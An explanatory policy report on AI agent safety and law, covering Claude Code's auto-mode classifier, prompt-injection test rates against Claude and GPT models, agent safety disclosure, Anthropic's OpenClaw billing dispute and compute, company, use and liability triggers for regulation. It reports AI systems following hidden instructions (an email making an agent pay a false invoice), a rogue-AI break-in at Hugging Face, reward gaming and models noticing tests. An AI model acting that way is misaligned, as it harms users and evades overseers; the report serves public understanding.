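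An automatic reviewer is a compromise between asking the user to approve every action and never asking. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. In the experiment with paid testers, it caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

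Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and cautious users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

The benefit seems to depend on the model. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts against those models succeeded on average, so auto mode had little room to improve the result. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

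Automatic review moves control from the user to the company. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they had little or no control over. Claude Code users can forbid specific actions or switch to another mode, but while auto mode is on, it ignores any of their rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. Given the approval figures, that probably protects more people than it harms, but it also means that a mistake in Anthropic's classifier can affect everyone who keeps the default.

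### What agent makers disclose

Few users could choose a safer agent by comparing published tests. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents they studied, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation.

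Many agent developers cite safety work on the underlying model, but that work leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions. These can change the result greatly, as the tests of one Kimi model in two frameworks showed. Of the agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety document about the agent itself, and all four come from companies that make their own models. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, although it was among the most autonomous products in the survey.

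A company that discloses no testing may still have done some. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and correspondence with developers, and just four companies sent substantive comments. Their survey describes the market on 31 December 2025, shortly before OpenClaw became popular. It still suggests that voluntary disclosure by all but the largest companies gives customers very little information.

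### The dispute over Claude subscriptions

In April 2026, Anthropic showed how much power a model company has over tools it didn't make. Many people ran OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription costing $20 to $200 a month. An agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). From 4 April, subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw, and Anthropic said other outside tools would follow. Users of these tools could still run Claude, but had to pay for what they used.

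Anthropic's stated reason was the load on its systems. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tools save computing by reusing text the model has already processed, which outside tools often failed to do. In January, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar had complained instead that outside tools sent unusual traffic without the telemetry (usage data) that Claude Code reports. He said this made it hard to help customers who had questions about usage limits or banned accounts.

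Critics thought Anthropic was trying to favour Claude Code, which subscriptions still covered. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product before moving to "lock out open source". He had joined OpenAI in February, so he also had a stake in the dispute. The exemption for Claude Code fits both explanations, because the tool cost Anthropic less to serve and competed with OpenClaw.

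The policy then changed repeatedly. In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20 to $200 at API prices. The developer Theo Browne said this would cut some people's usage by a factor of 25. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes the plan as an opening for OpenAI to attract heavy users to Codex. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside tools again draw on ordinary subscription limits.

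The April change did little for safety. It didn't alter OpenClaw's permissions, fix a flaw or check anyone's identity, and an owner who paid the higher price could run the same agent with the same access. Higher costs may have led some people to run fewer agents or to stop leaving them on all night. But Axios reported that others were considering running models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor misuse. Those who left Claude may have ended up with a model that follows hidden instructions more readily, since Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model in the OpenClaw attack studies.

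The telemetry complaint came closest to a safety reason, because a company that can't recognise an agent's normal traffic will have more trouble recognising abuse. But moving the same tool to metered billing didn't supply the missing data. Anthropic's April terms were about payment, although it could have used its leverage to ask for safer defaults, such as a sandbox, in return for subscription access.

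### The case for independent tools

Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, which has helped outsiders find its flaws and check the repairs. Claude Code is harder to examine. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher who studied an installed copy found a hidden channel that encoded where the user's traffic was going. Yet Claude Code was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found all eight kinds of safety information, so a company can publish a great deal about safety and still leave out something its users would want to know. Some model companies do let outsiders inspect their agents' code, including OpenAI with Codex and Google with its Gemini command-line agent.

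OpenClaw keeps its files and logs on the owner's computer, but this protects privacy less than it first seems, because a model hosted by another company receives whatever the agent needs to read. All the data stays on the computer only if the owner also runs the model there, and even then any program with access to the disk can read the logs.

Independent tools also let people choose a model and let outsiders add protections without waiting for the tool's developers. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* describes NemoClaw, which puts OpenClaw in a sandbox and blocks every network address that isn't on an approved list. Customers of a closed product can restrict the computer it runs on, but they depend on the company to change the agent itself.

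A choice of models matters more because so few companies supply them. Nearly all 30 agents in the survey relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a price rise, an outage or a drop in safety at one company can affect many products at once. A tool that works with several models lets its users switch suppliers. Without that option, the subscribers whom Anthropic cut off in April would have had less reason to expect a better offer.

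### When each party controls one layer

The usual reply is that divided control leaves nobody clearly responsible, which Staufer and colleagues call "accountability diffusion". Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an OpenClaw agent pay a false invoice. The model company can say that it never gave the agent access to the bank account. OpenClaw's developers can say that the owner did, and that their guide warned about it. The owner can say that no ordinary person could have foreseen the attack.

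OpenClaw's policy shows how a problem can go unaddressed when control is divided. The project usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a defined boundary, such as a login, an approval rule or the sandbox. This is reasonable for developers who can't fix the model, but because approval prompts and the sandbox are off by default, some harmful attacks have no such boundary to cross.

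A company that provides the model, the tool and the hosting has fewer other parties to blame and can repair whichever part failed. It can still blame the user, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case. Many closed products also divide control in the same way as OpenClaw. When a business builds an agent with HubSpot's tools, for instance, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. The objection therefore applies to any agent whose parts come from different parties, whether or not its code is open.

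Good logs would make it easier to find out which layer failed, because they can show what text the model received, what action it requested, which rule allowed that action and whether a person approved it. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. OpenClaw keeps a log by default, but the log is on the same computer as the agent, where an intruder or the agent may be able to change it.

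## Should the law target models, companies, access or products?

When a model company, a tool maker and a user each control part of an agent, lawmakers have to decide which of them to regulate. They also have to choose a trigger, the condition that makes a law's duties apply. Current laws and bills use several, including the amount of computing used to train a model, the size of its developer, the terms of access and the purpose of the product. Anyone who doesn't meet the trigger has no duties under that law, even if their product causes serious harm.

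### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

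California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Since January 2026, developers of models above that threshold have had to publish a report on each one they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

A developer can estimate the computing for the first stage of training before it starts:

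operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds only the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning and other later training add to the total.

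Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) because regulators can measure compute, developers know it in advance, and small firms can't afford enough of it to exceed a threshold by accident. But they would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine what their developers have to do.

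Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Small models often overtake larger ones within a year or two, so a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. If governments use compute anyway, she wants them to adjust the threshold as the field changes and use other measures alongside it.

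The EU's rule allows for some of this. The Commission can add a model below the 10²⁵ threshold to the list, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong there. California would have to change its law to do either.

### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026, Anthropic gave critics of compute thresholds their best evidence so far. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the figure can fairly be compared with the law's threshold.

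Another forum user pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute than the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the duty to report on each new model would not apply to those below the threshold, including some that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

The training-compute threshold may already have left a serious incident outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on 10²⁶ FLOPs for the rules not covering the Hugging Face break-in. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. But a lower threshold might not have closed it, because SB 53 counts the loss of control over a model as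 a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the break-in hurt nobody physically.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers' models. That would cover more of today's models, but that advantage might not last. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the lower threshold.

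David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, has the opposite worry. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says the leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would be 100 times too low and would burden small developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens this argument, since most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold, if they exceeded it at all. Other companies may use much more computing than Anthropic.

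Sacks and Hooker could both be right in the long run. As chips get cheaper, more startups will pass any fixed threshold, and as training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous models will stay below it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan warned, according to IT之家, that developers could game this measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score. Anthropic's larger recent models also misbehaved less in its automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pre-training could therefore lead companies to build less safe models, although Kaplan cautions that larger models may also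 be better at noticing when they are being tested.

Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, including its ability to evade monitoring, with measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. Both would take regulators more work than counting operations, so Heim and Koessler want an easier filter first.

### The company as a whole

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate AI developers instead of their models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose that the law apply to companies above a certain threshold, such as an amount of annual spending on AI research and development. The law could then cover a company's security, internal use of models and testing practices, whichever model was involved.

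A company trigger fits the evidence on harm before release better than a per-model threshold does. The mistakes that connected Anthropic's hacking tests to the internet were faults in how the company worked, and they affected several of its models. A company trigger would also make the argument over Claude's training compute less important, because Anthropic spends enough to qualify whether or not any particular model passes 10²⁶.

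It also protects small firms from fixed costs. If an annual audit cost $2 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on it, but a startup with $10 million would spend 20%. Even Sacks concedes, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

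However, a company's size is a poor guide to how many people its product can hurt. Character.AI had 21 million US accounts, but the winning bid for its business was only $24.7 million. A small developer might also create a dangerous model for very little money by copying or retraining a larger company's model. And a Chinese company that publishes its weights may have no office or income in the country that wants to regulate it.

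### Access

Laws could also set the terms of access to powerful models. The United States has gone furthest, through the voluntary early-access framework in the June 2026 executive order and the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but neither is a settled law on who may use which model. SB 53 leaves that decision to the developer.

A legal duty to vet users would make trusted access compulsory, so a company with lax checks couldn't win customers away from a careful one. But a legislature would have to decide who counts as a legitimate user, and the duty would have little effect once someone published a comparable model's weights.

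### Uses and products

Many people in the technology industry want governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has urged Congress to punish harmful uses instead of restricting model-building. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, made the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone was using them in a risky setting. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model also supports this position, though they accept some short-term limits on access.

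The EU's rules for high-risk uses are the most ambitious of this kind. They cover AI that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or marks exams. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, however small the underlying model. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

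A list of uses is easy to understand, and a regulator who knows hiring can judge a hiring tool. But lawmakers have to think of a use before they can list it. Companion chatbots aren't on the EU's list, although the Act requires their makers to tell users they are talking to AI.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

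SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, regardless of how the model was trained. It may well cover ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The law's protection for minors is weaker because it depends on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, and operators with poor age checks identify fewer of them. It also doesn't address training on users' approval, which helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

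Liability is more flexible because nobody has to list the dangerous designs in advance. Courts can consider a new kind of harm when someone sues over it, as a federal court in Florida did when it let the design claims against Character.AI proceed. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or missing warnings. Updated EU liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026.

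What a victim has to prove matters as much as the right to sue. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei says he wants to keep existing liability law, which he describes as covering companies that "fail to exercise reasonable care". That is a negligence standard, which is usually harder for a victim to meet. He also says that obeying AI safety rules should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits.

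Lawsuits work poorly against the largest risks, and they come after the harm. If a company worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its victims can't collect most of it, and the company had little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $1 billion. Rules about use don't cover a company's own research, where the Medicare breach began.

### Rules before training and release

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes federal rules that would start much earlier. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The new outline has five parts, which the conservative blog behind Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises in a hostile article:

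- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would examine models and could block their training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.
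- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that passed them without adequate safeguards.

The outline therefore combines triggers. The evaluators would supervise a whole company, while the last rule would depend on what a model can do. Unlike a rule that takes effect at release, that rule could have covered the break-ins during testing.

As a simplified example of the waiting period's effect, suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and needs its newest model to build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days and slow progress by a third. If AI then did so much of the research that building a model took only 30 days, the same wait would limit the company to about three models a year instead of twelve. The rule would matter most if progress sped up sharply, but the company would still build models faster than the two a year it managed before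 the rule.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, objects to the proposal for this reason. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could give false reassurance. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects companies to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own decisions.

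Others doubt Anthropic's motives. In October, a bill Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress leaked to the press. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only for imminent catastrophic harm. It is the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted, and Bullock thinks people should judge the company by this bill rather than by its chief executive's essays. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

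Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying but businesses with many small custom models can't. Limiting the rules to very large developers would address much of this objection, but not Hot Air's complaints that American law can't slow Chinese developers and that many of the people qualified to audit AI companies have ties to Anthropic.

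Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Amodei, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Of the proposals, this one relies most purely on capability. It would be hard to apply because current models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others, so a court would need to know which abilities count.

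### What Congress and the states have done

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts are circulating, some with bipartisan support, but that lawmakers haven't agreed on the main ideas or on whether federal law should override state law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump still opposes measures that could hinder the industry.

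States have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has also enacted SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

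In November, a panel advising Newsom recommended much stronger rules. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the state could order a company to halt a model immediately, and the company could then challenge the order in court. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that the state might assign auditors rather than let companies choose their own.

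| | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When could the government stop a model? | Only for imminent catastrophic harm | For unacceptable risk, even before release | For an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| What about state laws? | Would override some | States could go further in most areas | Would strengthen California's own |
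| Status in December 2026 | Anthropic says it will rewrite part | Outline for a future bill | Awaiting action by the legislature |

The panel also suggests that California could limit how much computing a company devotes to having AI do AI research, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. This would measure a company's research activity instead of the operations used to train a single model, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by training a model more efficiently. But companies would have to report the figure honestly, and inspectors would have to decide which work counts as AI research.

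None of these recommendations is law, and the legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon and considers a court challenge the greater risk. In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing law to sue OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face, which SB 53 had missed.

### Three cases

Whether a law covers a product depends on what triggers the law, as three hypothetical products show. The first is a powerful hacking model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that a large company shares only with vetted partners, some of them in Europe. The second is a companion chatbot with two million users, run by a small California company on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The third is a free agent tool that volunteers publish online. The volunteers train no model, sell nothing and have no company, and users connect the tool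 to whichever model they like.

| Trigger | Withheld hacking model | Companion chatbot | Free agent tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No |
| EU's 10²⁵ operations | Yes, once European partners have it | No | No |
| Company's size or spending | Yes | No | No |
| Legal duty to vet users | Yes | No | No one to carry it out |
| Checks before training or internal use | Yes | No | No |
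| High-risk uses in the EU | Only for a listed use | Only for a listed use | Only for a listed use |
| SB 243 | No | Yes | Not if people use it only for work |
| Product liability | After harm | After harm | Often no one to sue |

The hacking model and the companion chatbot have almost no triggers in common. A law that relied on compute or company size would leave the chatbot's users unprotected, and one limited to companion products would not cover the hacking model. Liability could apply to both, but only after they had hurt someone. The choice of compute threshold also matters, because the hacking model is above one of the two thresholds and below the other.

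Even combined, the triggers leave most of the free tool's risk unaddressed. The EU's new liability rules exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business, because the threat of lawsuits could stop volunteers from publishing useful programs. The law can instead cover businesses that use the tool, sell it or provide services for it. An employer that uses it to screen job applicants takes on duties under the EU's high-risk rules once they apply, and a company that sells a product containing the tool can be liable for its defects. Lawmakers could also require the model's provider to monitor misuse, or the site that distributes add-on skills to check them for malware. But if someone runs the tool at home with an open-weight model, that person may be the only one the law can hold responsible.
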